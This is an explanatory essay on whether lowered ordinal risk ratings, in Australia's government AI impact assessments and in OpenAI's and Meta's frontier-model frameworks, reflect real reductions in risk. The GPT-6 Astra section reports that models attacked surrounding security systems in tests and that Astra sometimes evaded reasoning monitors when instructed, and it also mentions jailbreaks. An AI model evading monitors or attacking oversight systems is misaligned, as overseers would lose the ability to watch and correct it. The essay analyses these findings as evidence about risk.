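# Whether Revised Ordinal Risk Ratings Reflect Real Reductions in AI Risk

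## Risk ratings and what it means to revise one

A risk rating is a label from an ordered set, such as "low", "medium" or "high", that an organisation assigns to a risk. Armed forces, the aviation industry and drug manufacturers have long used such labels, and governments and AI developers now apply them to artificial intelligence. Organisations also revise their ratings. When a department adds a safety measure to an AI system and lowers the system's rating from "high" to "medium", the system may have become safer, as most readers will assume. But the department could also have reached the lower rating by redefining "medium", by assessing a narrower use of the system, by learning more about a danger that had not changed, or by assuming that the new measure works. Two assessors might also give the same system different labels.

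Risk here means how likely a specified harm is over a stated period, combined with how severe the harm would be. For example, "Within a year of launch, the chatbot will misstate a rule and many people will lose a payment" names a harm and a period, so someone could later check whether it happened, which they couldn't do with "The chatbot is risky." This risk falls if the error becomes less likely or does less damage, for instance because the department quickly finds the affected people and pays them back.

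### Ordinal scales

Risk labels form an ordinal scale, a set of ordered labels with no stated distance between them. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed four types of scale. A nominal scale, such as the numbers on football shirts, only distinguishes one thing from another. An ordinal scale adds order, so a mineralogist can rank minerals by hardness without knowing how much harder one is than the next. An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, adds equal steps. A ratio scale, such as length, adds a true zero, and it is the only one of the four on which it makes sense to call one value twice another.

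The practical difference is how much one can change the numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, any change that keeps the order preserves the information, so levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could just as well be numbered 1, 2, 3, 10, 20. Stevens concluded that means and standard deviations computed on ordinal numbers are wrong to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal. He admitted that such calculations often give useful results and did not want to ban them, but he urged caution about the conclusions.

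That caution applies to revised risk ratings, because many organisations number their levels and multiply likelihood by severity. Suppose an official first rates a risk at likelihood 4 and severity 4, for a score of 16, and later at likelihood 2 and severity 4, for a score of 8. The score has halved. With the alternative numbers, the same two judgements give 10 × 10 = 100 and 2 × 10 = 20, a fall of four fifths. Only the numbering differs between the two calculations, so neither figure measures how much the risk changed. The levels show only that the official now considers the harm less likely than before, and equally severe.

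### The Australian impact assessment tool

The Australian Government's AI impact assessment tool shows how officials arrive at a risk rating and revise it. The tool is a twelve-section form for government teams working on a particular use of AI. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI impact assessment tool*, the agency piloted an earlier draft with 21 volunteer agencies from September to November 2024. The updated policy behind the tool dates from 1 December 2025 and, according to the agency, gives government bodies until 15 December 2026 to introduce impact assessments for every AI use within its scope.

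Each assessment needs an assessing officer to complete it and an approving officer with the authority to approve it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) allows the assessing officer to be a risk specialist or a project officer from the business area introducing the system. The person who rates the risk may therefore work for the team that wants the system. The agency advises assessing officers to seek peer review and expert input, but does not require them to consult experts.

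The officer rates eight kinds of risk, including unfair discrimination, loss of privacy, and harm to people, organisations or the environment. For each, the officer picks a level of likelihood and a level of consequence, the agency's term for severity. The agency describes the levels in words, and the numbers in the table below only show their order. The percentages come from the 2024 pilot, where the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice* attached a probability band to each likelihood level. The severity descriptions paraphrase the 2025 guidance on harm to the public.

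| Level | Likelihood (2024 pilot) | Severity of harm to the public (2025 guidance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare: less than 5% | Insignificant: glitches with no real harm |
| 2 | Unlikely: 5–30% | Minor: isolated incidents with mild effects |
| 3 | Possible: 31–60% | Moderate: noticeable negative effects |
| 4 | Likely: 61–90% | Major: significant harm, distress and potentially lasting damage |
| 5 | Almost certain: 91% and above | Severe: widespread, profound harm to broad segments of the public |

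The pilot bands refer to the "foreseeable future", which has no fixed length. A 70% chance of harm within a month is far worse than a 70% chance within five years. Two officers who agree on every fact could therefore choose different levels because they have different periods in mind.

A risk matrix then turns the two levels into one rating. The officer finds the row for the likelihood and the column for the severity, and the cell where they meet holds the rating. This is the matrix in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, which belongs to an earlier version of the government's AI policy:

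| Likelihood | Insignificant (1) | Minor (2) | Moderate (3) | Major (4) | Severe (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (5) | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely (4) | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (3) | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (2) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare (1) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

Six of the grid's 25 cells are labelled low, eleven medium and eight high, so quite different risks must share a label. This is one of several known defects of risk matrices.

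The same official uses this procedure to rate both inherent and residual risk. Inherent risk is the risk before the mitigations under assessment, where a mitigation is any measure meant to reduce the likelihood or severity of a harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains once those mitigations are in place. The Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Inherent risk assessment* defines inherent risk as the risk under standard operating conditions, with existing baseline or standard controls already at work, rather than the risk of the technology alone. If a department runs all its software behind a login and a content filter, the inherent rating of its chatbot already accounts for both. A department without the filter could give the same chatbot a higher inherent rating, and both departments would have followed the definition.

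Under the New Zealand Government's *Find the final risk ratings*, officials consider existing controls only when they move from the initial rating to the final one. The chatbot's existing content filter would help explain the fall between those two ratings, whereas in Australia it would lower the starting rating. The New Zealand assessment could therefore show a larger fall for the same chatbot with the same protections.

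Australia has also changed which mitigations count towards its first risk rating. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Threshold assessment*, officers in the 2024 pilot rated each risk after allowing for mitigations that were in place or planned. If a risk was above "low", they could change the system's scope, function or controls until every risk was low, and so avoid a full assessment. The 2025 tool excludes new mitigations from this first rating. An agency could therefore rate a system "low" in the pilot and "medium" for inherent risk in 2026 even though neither the system nor the danger had changed.

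### A chatbot rated twice

In a hypothetical example of the whole procedure, a department that pays a disability allowance plans a chatbot to answer the public's questions about who qualifies. The harm is that the chatbot misstates a rule to everyone who asks about it, and many people go without money they are owed. The department assesses the risk of this harm over the twelve months after launch.

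1. The project team checks whether the policy applies. It does, on more than one ground: members of the public will deal directly with an AI system whose answers no human reviews, and an error could do them more than insignificant harm.
2. The assessing officer, who comes from the project team, judges the likelihood. Trials have turned up several misstated rules, and the officer chooses "likely", level 4.
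3. The same officer judges the severity. Loss of a disability allowance would cause distress and perhaps lasting damage, so the officer chooses "major", level 4.
4. The matrix gives "high" for likely and major. Here the officer has no discretion, because the agency has already fixed the content of every cell.
5. The officer rates the other seven kinds of risk in the same way. None comes out above "medium", but under the agency's rule the highest single rating becomes the overall one, so the chatbot's overall inherent rating is "high".
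6. The approving officer approves the inherent ratings. Had they all been "low", the assessment could have ended there. With a "high", the team must complete the remaining sections of the form, and the department must have a governance body for high-risk AI.
7. The team adds a mitigation: a member of staff will read every answer about eligibility before the chatbot sends it.
8. The assessing officer revises the likelihood to "unlikely", level 2, on the view that staff who know the rules will catch most errors. The severity stays at "major", level 4, because an error that slips past the staff would do as much damage as before.
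9. The matrix gives "medium" for unlikely and major. The officer enters the mitigation in a summary table, explains how it influenced the residual rating, and chooses an overall residual rating for the chatbot, also "medium".
10. The governance body reviews the case and may add recommendations.

The rating fell from "high" to "medium" because one official replaced a 4 with a 2 at step 8. The Digital Transformation Agency requires the officer at this step to summarise the mitigations that "have been or will be applied" and explain their effect on the rating. The form records "medium" whether the explanation draws on a trial in which reviewers caught a known share of planted errors or expresses a hope about reviewers the department has yet to hire. In the pilot, the Digital Transformation Agency's *11. Internal review and next steps* similarly had officials list the agreed measures and rate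 the residual risk using the same matrix they had used the first time.

After launch, the team has to monitor the chatbot. The Digital Transformation Agency requires a formal re-validation if the scope, usage or operation of the system changes materially, and if that changes the assessment, the relevant officer or governance body must approve it again. A department that let its reviewers check only one answer in ten would have made such a change, and the original explanation would no longer support its "medium" rating.

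### Four possible outcomes

When an organisation reconsiders a rating after adding a mitigation, it either lowers the rating or leaves it alone. Meanwhile the risk itself has either fallen or not. The combinations are these:

| | The risk fell | The risk did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating lowered** | Correct revision | False reassurance |
| **Rating unchanged** | Unnoticed improvement | Correct lack of revision |

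A risk that has grown belongs in the right-hand column too, and a lowered rating is then more misleading still.

The chatbot can illustrate each cell with some invented probabilities. Suppose the true chance of the harm within the year was 75% without review. If the reviewers' work lowers it to 20%, the chance is in the "unlikely" band, and the move from "high" to "medium" is correct. If the reviewers instead have a long queue and approve every answer unread, the chance is still 75%, in the "likely" band. If the officer writes "unlikely" anyway, the department has false reassurance. If the officer notices the problem and keeps the rating at "high", the unchanged rating is correct.

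False reassurance causes harm through the decisions people base on the rating. The governance body allows the launch, and managers see no need for a second safeguard. They may also extend the chatbot to other payments or close the telephone line that claimants used to call with questions. Claimants suffer most of the harm, though they took no part in the rating and may never learn that the advice was wrong.

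A risk can fall without its rating changing, even if the officer makes no mistake. For example, if review cuts the chance of a major harm by two fifths, from 75% to 45%, the likelihood moves from "likely" to "possible", but the matrix gives a "high" rating at both levels. A department that doesn't notice the improvement may spend money on controls it does not need, or abandon a service that would have helped people. It may also decide that the reviewers achieve nothing and reassign them, which would return the risk to its original level.

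When a harm is grave and hard to reverse, false reassurance is usually worse than an unnecessary control. The Digital Transformation Agency is similarly cautious in its instructions for inherent ratings, which require officers who are uncertain, or who disagree, to choose the higher rating. That rule makes false reassurance rarer but produces more ratings that are too high. It does little to prevent false reassurance when an officer is confident but wrong about a mitigation.

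People outside the organisation usually see the two labels and perhaps a paragraph of explanation. They can tell from these whether the rating fell, but they have to work out whether the risk did, meaning whether the specified harm has become less likely or less severe over the stated period, and by how much.

To judge whether a revised rating reflects a real reduction in risk, a reader first establishes what each rating describes, including those on scales that AI developers write for themselves, and how much the risk could change within a level or between levels. The reader then considers what else could explain a lower rating and whether the raters could detect a change in risk at all. Measurements of the mitigation, records of incidents and numerical estimates of the risk provide evidence that the labels alone cannot.

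## Establishing what the rating describes

A reader can compare two ratings only if both describe the same thing. In the chatbot example, "high" and "medium" referred to the same system, harm and year, and the officer took both from the same matrix. But companies that develop AI models mostly write their own scales, and the same word can mean quite different things on different scales.

### Questions to settle before comparing

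The most important question is whether a label describes what a system can do, how good its protections are, or how much risk remains. A pesticide is just as toxic in a locked shed as on a kitchen table, but it is much less likely to poison anyone in the shed. Moving it there would lower a rating of the residual risk without changing its toxicity rating. Many AI developers rate dangerous capabilities, which are like toxicity in this example. They define a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards are mitigations built into or around an AI system, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. The developers judge separately whether these are good enough. Other labels, such as Anthropic's "very low" and "low", describe the risk itself.

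A rating may cover one model, one way of releasing that model, or everything a company runs. Suppose a company releases a new model with better safeguards and keeps selling the old one. The new model may deserve a lower rating than the old one, but the company may now create more risk overall, because criminals can misuse either model.

A rating can also describe either absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk, and marginal risk is the part that one model adds to what people could already do without it. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1.0% without a company's model and 1.5% with it, so the model's marginal risk is 0.5 percentage points. A competitor then releases a similar model with weak safeguards, which raises the chance to 1.5% without the first company's model and 1.6% with it. The first model's marginal risk has fallen to 0.1 percentage points, and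 the company could lower a marginal rating accordingly, even though the attack has become more likely.

Finally, a reader needs to know what period and which threat models the rating covers. A company that assesses six months instead of a year can roughly halve a small probability without making anyone safer. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, and by which steps. One might have criminals using an AI system to break into hospitals, and another might have the system attacking computers without being instructed to. A rating that covers only the criminals is not comparable with one that covers both.

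### OpenAI's 2023 risk levels

OpenAI has changed its answers to several of these questions since 2023. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (OpenAI, 2023), a policy on catastrophic risks from its own models, introduced four levels in December of that year, from "low" to "critical". The levels applied separately to cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the policy with version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which kept only the two highest levels and rewrote their definitions. The table paraphrases both sets of definitions for cybersecurity. An exploit is a working method of attack through a software flaw, a zero-day is a flaw still unknown to the software's makers, and a hardened target is a well-protected one.

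| Level | 2023 beta | April 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with work such as translation or data analysis | No such level |
| Medium | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | No such level |
| High | Develops valuable exploits against hardened targets unaided, or carries out such operations when given a detailed strategy | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
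| Critical | Develops zero-day exploits of every severity across all software projects unaided, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Develops zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |

OpenAI called the 2023 levels "risk levels", but every definition in the table describes what a model can do, without giving a probability or a time period. To estimate the risk, a reader would also need to know who wants to attack, how often they would try, and what would stop them.

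In the beta, OpenAI tried to account for protections by planning two scores for each model in each category. Staff would run the same tests on versions of the model without mitigations, including some they had specially trained for misuse, and then on a version with mitigations. If the pre-mitigation score was "high" or above, OpenAI had to protect the model more strongly against theft. It could release the model only if the post-mitigation score was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below.

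A fall from "high" to "medium" after mitigation would therefore have had a large practical effect, because it would have allowed OpenAI to release the model. But the method made the fall hard to interpret. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions about making a weapon. After OpenAI trains it to refuse, it answers only 5. Its score would fall, although it has probably kept most of its knowledge. A user who finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around the refusals, could recover many of the other 75 answers.

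Repeating the tests could also miss a real improvement. OpenAI suggested that it might reduce the risk from a dangerous model by restricting access to trusted users. This could help a great deal without changing the model's test results. In its list of changes for version 2, OpenAI described re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model as flawed, and replaced this approach with an assessment of each safeguard.

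### The o3-mini scorecard

In January 2025 OpenAI published the *OpenAI o3-mini System Card*, a report on the testing and risks of o3-mini, a model that works through problems in steps before answering. In the report's scorecard, OpenAI rated the model "medium" overall. It also rated the model "medium" for persuasion, for autonomy and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and "low" for cybersecurity. o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to reach "medium" for autonomy, because it was better at coding and research engineering than earlier models.

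The scorecard has one rating in each category, not separate ratings for before and after mitigation, so it gives no evidence of whether the mitigations lowered any rating. In the introduction, OpenAI attached the overall "medium" to "o3-mini (Pre-Mitigation)". A reader might well assume that the scorecard shows post-mitigation scores, though, because just below the ratings OpenAI printed the rule that only a model with a post-mitigation score of "medium" or below could be released.

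OpenAI did not need a lower rating to release o3-mini, because a model already at "medium" without mitigations would meet the rule as long as the mitigations did not make it more dangerous. The same was probably true of every model OpenAI released under the beta. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, had so far not been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If so, OpenAI had not yet needed mitigations to lower any model from "high" to "medium" in those areas. Mitigations could still have lowered a score from "medium" to "low" on one of the other cards, but that would not have affected whether OpenAI could release the model.

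### Capability thresholds since April 2025

OpenAI gave a similar reason for dropping the "low" and "medium" levels in version 2, saying they had played no operational part in its decisions. A model rated "medium" in January 2025 would have had no corresponding label that May, even if nobody had altered it. The company also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research. It continued to track biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity, and added AI self-improvement, meaning a system's ability to speed up AI research.

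Version 2 separates the danger of a model from the quality of its protections. OpenAI set out the procedure as follows:

1. Staff test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request for safety reasons, and give it the best available tools. They want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides from the results and other evidence whether the model has reached the High or the Critical threshold.
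3. If it has, staff list the ways in which the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the residual risk.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or ask for stronger safeguards.
5. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which the company's board of directors can reverse.

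A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, even if the company never releases it. Severe harm here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The label from step 2 applies to the model, while the judgement at step 4 applies to a particular release. If OpenAI let customers retrain a model or published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it might have to repeat the step 4 judgement even though the model was the same. Neither step has a stated time period.

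Marginal risk enters the procedure twice. First, the High threshold for biology is defined relative to what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021. This baseline is fixed, so a competitor's new model does not change the label. Second, at step 4, the Safety Advisory Group considers how much danger other companies' models create. If another developer released a High or Critical model with weaker protections, OpenAI could relax its own requirements, and the same model could then pass with weaker safeguards than before. OpenAI would first have to conclude that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the other developer.

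The framework does not give a figure for when a risk has been "sufficiently" minimized. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, praises the way the framework relates tests to mitigations but calls its sections on safeguards a weak commitment because they give no level of assurance. OpenAI does require a measure and a minimum result for each safeguard, and lists possible evidence such as how often testers succeed in breaking it, but does not publish the minimum results in the framework. When OpenAI says it has sufficiently minimized a risk, readers can conclude that the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, but they need the underlying tests to judge how large that risk is.

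### How risk can fall while a model stays "High"

Because staff remove the model's refusals before testing it, better safeguards normally have no effect on the label. Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts in a year to use a High model for cyberattacks. The safeguards stop 800, and 200 succeed. OpenAI then installs a better classifier, and only 50 of the next year's 1,000 attempts succeed. If the attacks are no more harmful than before, the danger has fallen by three quarters. The model is still rated High, because it could do just as much damage without the safeguards.

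If criminals discovered a new jailbreak and 400 attempts succeeded in the third year, the model would again be rated High. Readers couldn't learn about either change from the label. They might not learn much more from the judgement at step 4, which only distinguishes sufficient safeguards from insufficient ones. The Safety Advisory Group could have accepted 200 successful attacks and then 50, and outsiders would have read the same words both times.

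OpenAI could still have good grounds for removing a High label. It could erase dangerous knowledge from the model, for instance by filtering the training data or by a technique called unlearning. That would reduce what the model can do, provided that nobody could easily restore the knowledge. Alternatively, the company might have applied the label as a precaution. OpenAI's later policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains that the company had sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but could not rule it out. If better tests later ruled it out, the company would have learned that the model was less dangerous than it feared, but the risk itself would not have changed.

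### The Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 OpenAI applied its highest label, Critical, for the first time. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

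The evidence for the label concerned Astra's abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and found and used two zero-days while taking it. When experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system, it broke out of the browser's protected environment and gained full control of the operating system.

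In the same announcement, OpenAI stated that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm for it to be released. This is consistent with the Critical label, because the label describes what Astra could do and the statement describes what OpenAI expects the safeguards to prevent. News reports can blur this difference. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) said Astra represented a "critical" cybersecurity risk under the framework. Readers could conclude that the released product was critically dangerous, which OpenAI denied, or that the risk had risen since Sol, which does not follow from the label.

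Some of OpenAI's results suggest that the risk might even have fallen. In its own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so nearly five times as many got past Sol's refusals. If attackers tried equally often, real attacks resembled these tests and the other safeguards worked equally well for both models, Astra would create less risk than Sol unless each successful request to Astra did nearly five times as much harm. It might well do so, because Astra is much better at finding and exploiting flaws. Residual risk could therefore have either risen or fallen when the rating went from High to Critical.

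The other evidence on safeguards is mixed. OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that monitoring had become harder. The company watches for misconduct partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when staff told it to, for example in certain sabotage tasks, and OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests with such instructions.

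Residual risk also depends on who has access to which capabilities. OpenAI initially planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and to expand access later for defensive purposes. A tester and an ordinary customer would use a model with the same Critical label, but the tester could do more damage with it. If OpenAI widened access, the residual risk could grow without a change in the label.

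Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could have released a model with a "critical" pre-mitigation score only if its post-mitigation score was "medium" or below. A scorecard showing both scores would have recorded a fall of at least two levels. Astra might not have started from "critical" under those rules, however, because the corresponding part of the 2023 definition required the ability to exploit unknown flaws across *all* software projects. OpenAI's summary of Astra's designation referred to this ability in *many* well-protected systems.

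### Whether a later version exists

OpenAI used the April 2025 definition of Critical when it designated Astra, so version 2 was still in force, though it was already due for replacement. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, added that the company was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a version 3 by then.

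The delay matters for Astra because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It also said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2026 the company paused some training and described the protections it had added. But version 2 contains worked-out examples of safeguards only for High models, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient for a Critical one. If a future version moves the thresholds, readers will also need to know which version each label is based on before comparing Astra with its successors.

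### OpenAI's legal tiers and Meta's levels

OpenAI already sorts models on a second scale, Tiers 1 to 3, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. For cybersecurity, Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, and Tier 2 closely resembles High. The biological weapons tiers correspond in much the same way.

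The two scales address harms of different sizes. The legal framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A safeguard could reduce the risk of the larger harms enough but still leave too much risk of the smaller ones. The legal framework also has tiers for loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It lists harmful manipulation as a risk, though OpenAI has not yet defined tiers for it. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for most of these risks, but the tiers describe what a model can do.

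Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 takes another approach, starting from catastrophic outcomes and working backwards to the threat scenarios that could cause them. OpenAI credits the framework as a partial source for its own choice of what to track. A model is "moderate" if it would not significantly help anyone carry out a threat scenario, and "high" if it would help significantly without making the scenario possible. It is "critical" if it would uniquely make at least one scenario possible and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned release. Meta's policy was to release models at "moderate", withhold them at "high" until mitigations brought them down, and stop development at "critical".

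Meta's "high" is therefore closer to a residual risk rating than OpenAI's. A safeguard that blocked the dangerous help could move a model from "high" to "moderate" at Meta, but the model would stay High at OpenAI. Meta's levels also measure marginal risk, as the word "uniquely" implies. If free software came to offer the same help, a model might no longer be the only route to the outcome, so its level could fall even though the outcome had become more likely.

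The table shows what a one-level fall would mean on each of these scales and includes the Australian rating from the chatbot example for comparison.

| Scale | What the label describes | What a fall of one level would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Australian impact assessment, residual rating | The risk that remains from one use of AI | An official judged the harm less likely or less severe, perhaps because of mitigations still to come |
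| 2023 beta, pre-mitigation score | What the model can do without mitigations | The model did worse on the tests, or the testers got less out of it |
| 2023 beta, post-mitigation score | What testers can still get out of the model with mitigations in place | The model gave less dangerous help on the same tests, perhaps only because it refused; from "high" to "medium", OpenAI could release it |
| Preparedness Framework since April 2025, Critical to High | What the model can do with its refusals removed | OpenAI no longer believes that the model has Critical abilities; the safeguards may be no better |
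| Preparedness Framework since April 2025, judgement on safeguards | Whether the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk for a particular release | No such fall is possible, because the answer is only yes or no |
| Frontier Governance Framework, Tier 3 to Tier 2 | What the model can do, with smaller disasters in scope | For cyber and biological risks, much the same as a fall from Critical to High |
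| Meta's 2025 framework, "high" to "moderate" | How much the model would help someone cause a catastrophe, after mitigations | The model no longer helps significantly, because of better safeguards or because other tools now offer the same help |

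## How much risk can change within and between levels

Suppose two ratings describe the same system, harm and period on the same scale, and the second is one level lower. Even if both ratings are correct, the reduction in risk could be tiny or enormous, because each level covers a range of risks. How large it can be depends on how wide the two levels are.

### Levels as intervals

Organisations that put numbers on their levels often make each level span a factor of ten. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives an example of a likelihood level running from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year at one site. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) also uses tenfold levels to rate the risks of catching various infections from donated blood. Its "low" frequencies run from 0.0001 to 0.001 and its "medium" ones from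 0.001 to 0.01. The examples below apply these two levels to the probability of a harm within a year.

Let w be the number by which one multiplies a level's lower limit to get its upper limit, so that w is 10 for tenfold levels. If an organisation lowers a rating by k levels, the possible reductions follow in four steps:

1. The old level runs from some probability a up to a × w.
2. Each step down divides both limits by w, so the new level runs from a ÷ wᵏ up to a ÷ wᵏ⁻¹.
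3. The reduction is smallest if the risk started at the bottom of the old level and ended at the top of the new one. Dividing a by a ÷ wᵏ⁻¹ gives wᵏ⁻¹.
4. The reduction is largest if the risk started at the top of the old level and ended at the bottom of the new one. Dividing a × w by a ÷ wᵏ gives wᵏ⁺¹.

The old risk was therefore between wᵏ⁻¹ and wᵏ⁺¹ times as large as the new one. The table gives the results for three widths.

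| Change in the rating | Twofold levels | Fivefold levels | Tenfold levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anything from a doubling to a halving | Anything from a fivefold rise to a fivefold fall | Anything from a tenfold rise to a tenfold fall |
| One level lower | Risk fell 1 to 4 times | Risk fell 1 to 25 times | Risk fell 1 to 100 times |
| Two levels lower | 2 to 8 times | 5 to 125 times | 10 to 1,000 times |
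| Three levels lower | 4 to 16 times | 25 to 625 times | 100 to 10,000 times |

Narrower levels reduce the largest possible fall in risk, but they don't change the smallest possible fall when a rating drops by one level. That minimum is a factor of w⁰, which is 1 at any width, so the risk may have barely changed. Readers can infer that risk fell by at least a known factor greater than 1 only when an organisation lowers the rating by at least two levels.

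Suppose a company on the tenfold scale cuts the annual probability of a harm from 0.009 to 0.0011, about an eighth of what it was. Its label is still "medium". A second company cuts its probability by only 2%, from 0.00101 to 0.00099, and its label changes from "medium" to "low". Across 100,000 sites, the first improvement would prevent about 790 incidents a year and the second would prevent about two. A third company could also move from "medium" to "low" by cutting its probability from 0.0099 to 0.000101, a 98-fold reduction. Outsiders who saw only the labels could not distinguish this change from the second company's.

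These borders can influence which risks an organisation chooses to reduce. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes a method that carmakers use to set safety requirements for vehicle components. A component just above the border between the top two levels needs about twice the development effort of one just below it, so an engineer who argues a borderline component down a level saves about half the work. A blog post, *Color and Risk Evaluation*, quotes experiments in which people sometimes preferred a reduction that moved a risk into a new colour on a matrix, even when it had no advantage. The researchers did not find the effect consistently and wanted others to replicate it. If the effect is real, managers might well fund the second company's improvement ahead of the first's.

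Where levels have different widths, a reader can calculate the range of possible reductions from their limits. The smallest reduction is the old level's lower limit divided by the new level's upper limit, and the largest is the old level's upper limit divided by the new level's lower limit. Under the probability bands from Australia's 2024 pilot, a fall from "almost certain" to "likely" means the risk fell by a factor of at most 1.6. The factor could be as high as 12 for a fall from "possible" to "unlikely". It has no upper limit for a fall from "unlikely" to "rare", because "rare" covers everything below 5%, including one chance in a million. The chatbot's two-level fall, from "likely" to "unlikely", implies a factor between 2 and 18.

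On a linear scale with levels of equal width, such as 0–20% and 20–40%, a risk at the low end, where most serious risks lie, can change many times over without changing level. Krisper calculates that a linear scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.1 would need 1,000 levels, while a logarithmic scale, in which each level is a fixed multiple of the one before, could cover the same range with four. But these levels are wide. BCS's *risk assessment frames of reference* points out that potential losses of $12,000 and $95,000 fall into the same tenfold level, though the larger loss could do a business much more harm.

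If severity levels are also tenfold wide, the true severity could rise or fall almost tenfold without changing level. When an official lowers the likelihood by two levels and leaves the severity level unchanged, the likelihood has fallen by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but the overall risk has fallen by a factor between 1 and 10,000. The narrower range applies to the overall risk only if the reader has reason to think the harm would be exactly as bad as before.

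### Arithmetic on level numbers

In the earlier example of multiplied level numbers, lowering the likelihood from 4 to 2 halved the score, from 16 to 8. If each likelihood level covers a tenfold range and the actual severity is unchanged, the risk fell by a factor of between 10 and 1,000, which is much more than half.

Multiplying the level numbers goes wrong here because each level is ten times the one below, so its number is roughly a logarithm, and to multiply two quantities one adds their logarithms. An official who added the level numbers would see the total fall from 8 to 6, and could read the two steps as a roughly hundredfold reduction, which is in the middle of the true range. In the carmakers' method, engineers likewise rate severity, exposure and controllability on logarithmic scales and add the numbers. But addition only makes sense if a step means the same factor on every scale.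 Krisper warns that if one scale is linear and another logarithmic, a step on either changes the score equally, even though the step on the logarithmic scale changes the risk far more.

The apparent improvement also depends on the starting level. At severity 5, a fall in likelihood from level 5 to level 4 lowers the score from 25 to 20, or by a fifth, while a fall from level 2 to level 1 lowers it from 10 to 5, or by half. If each level spans a tenfold range of likelihood, both falls allow the same range of actual reductions. Krisper adds that a value near the border between levels 2 and 1 may hardly have moved when its level drops and the score halves.

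Some methods also include numbers for protections. In failure mode and effects analysis, a technique for finding weaknesses in products, engineers multiply severity and other factors by a number for how easily they could detect a failure. Krisper objects that this number can cut the score drastically without reducing the hazard. Detection reduces risk if someone can act on it in time, but the score falls by the same factor whether or not anyone can.

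Multiplied scores can rank harms in an order that few people would defend. Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018), a guest article on aviation safety, examines a matrix published by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority in which a frequent nuisance scores 10 and an event that might cause serious injuries scores 9. An airline's score could therefore rise if it eliminated the risk of injuries but was left with a frequent nuisance.

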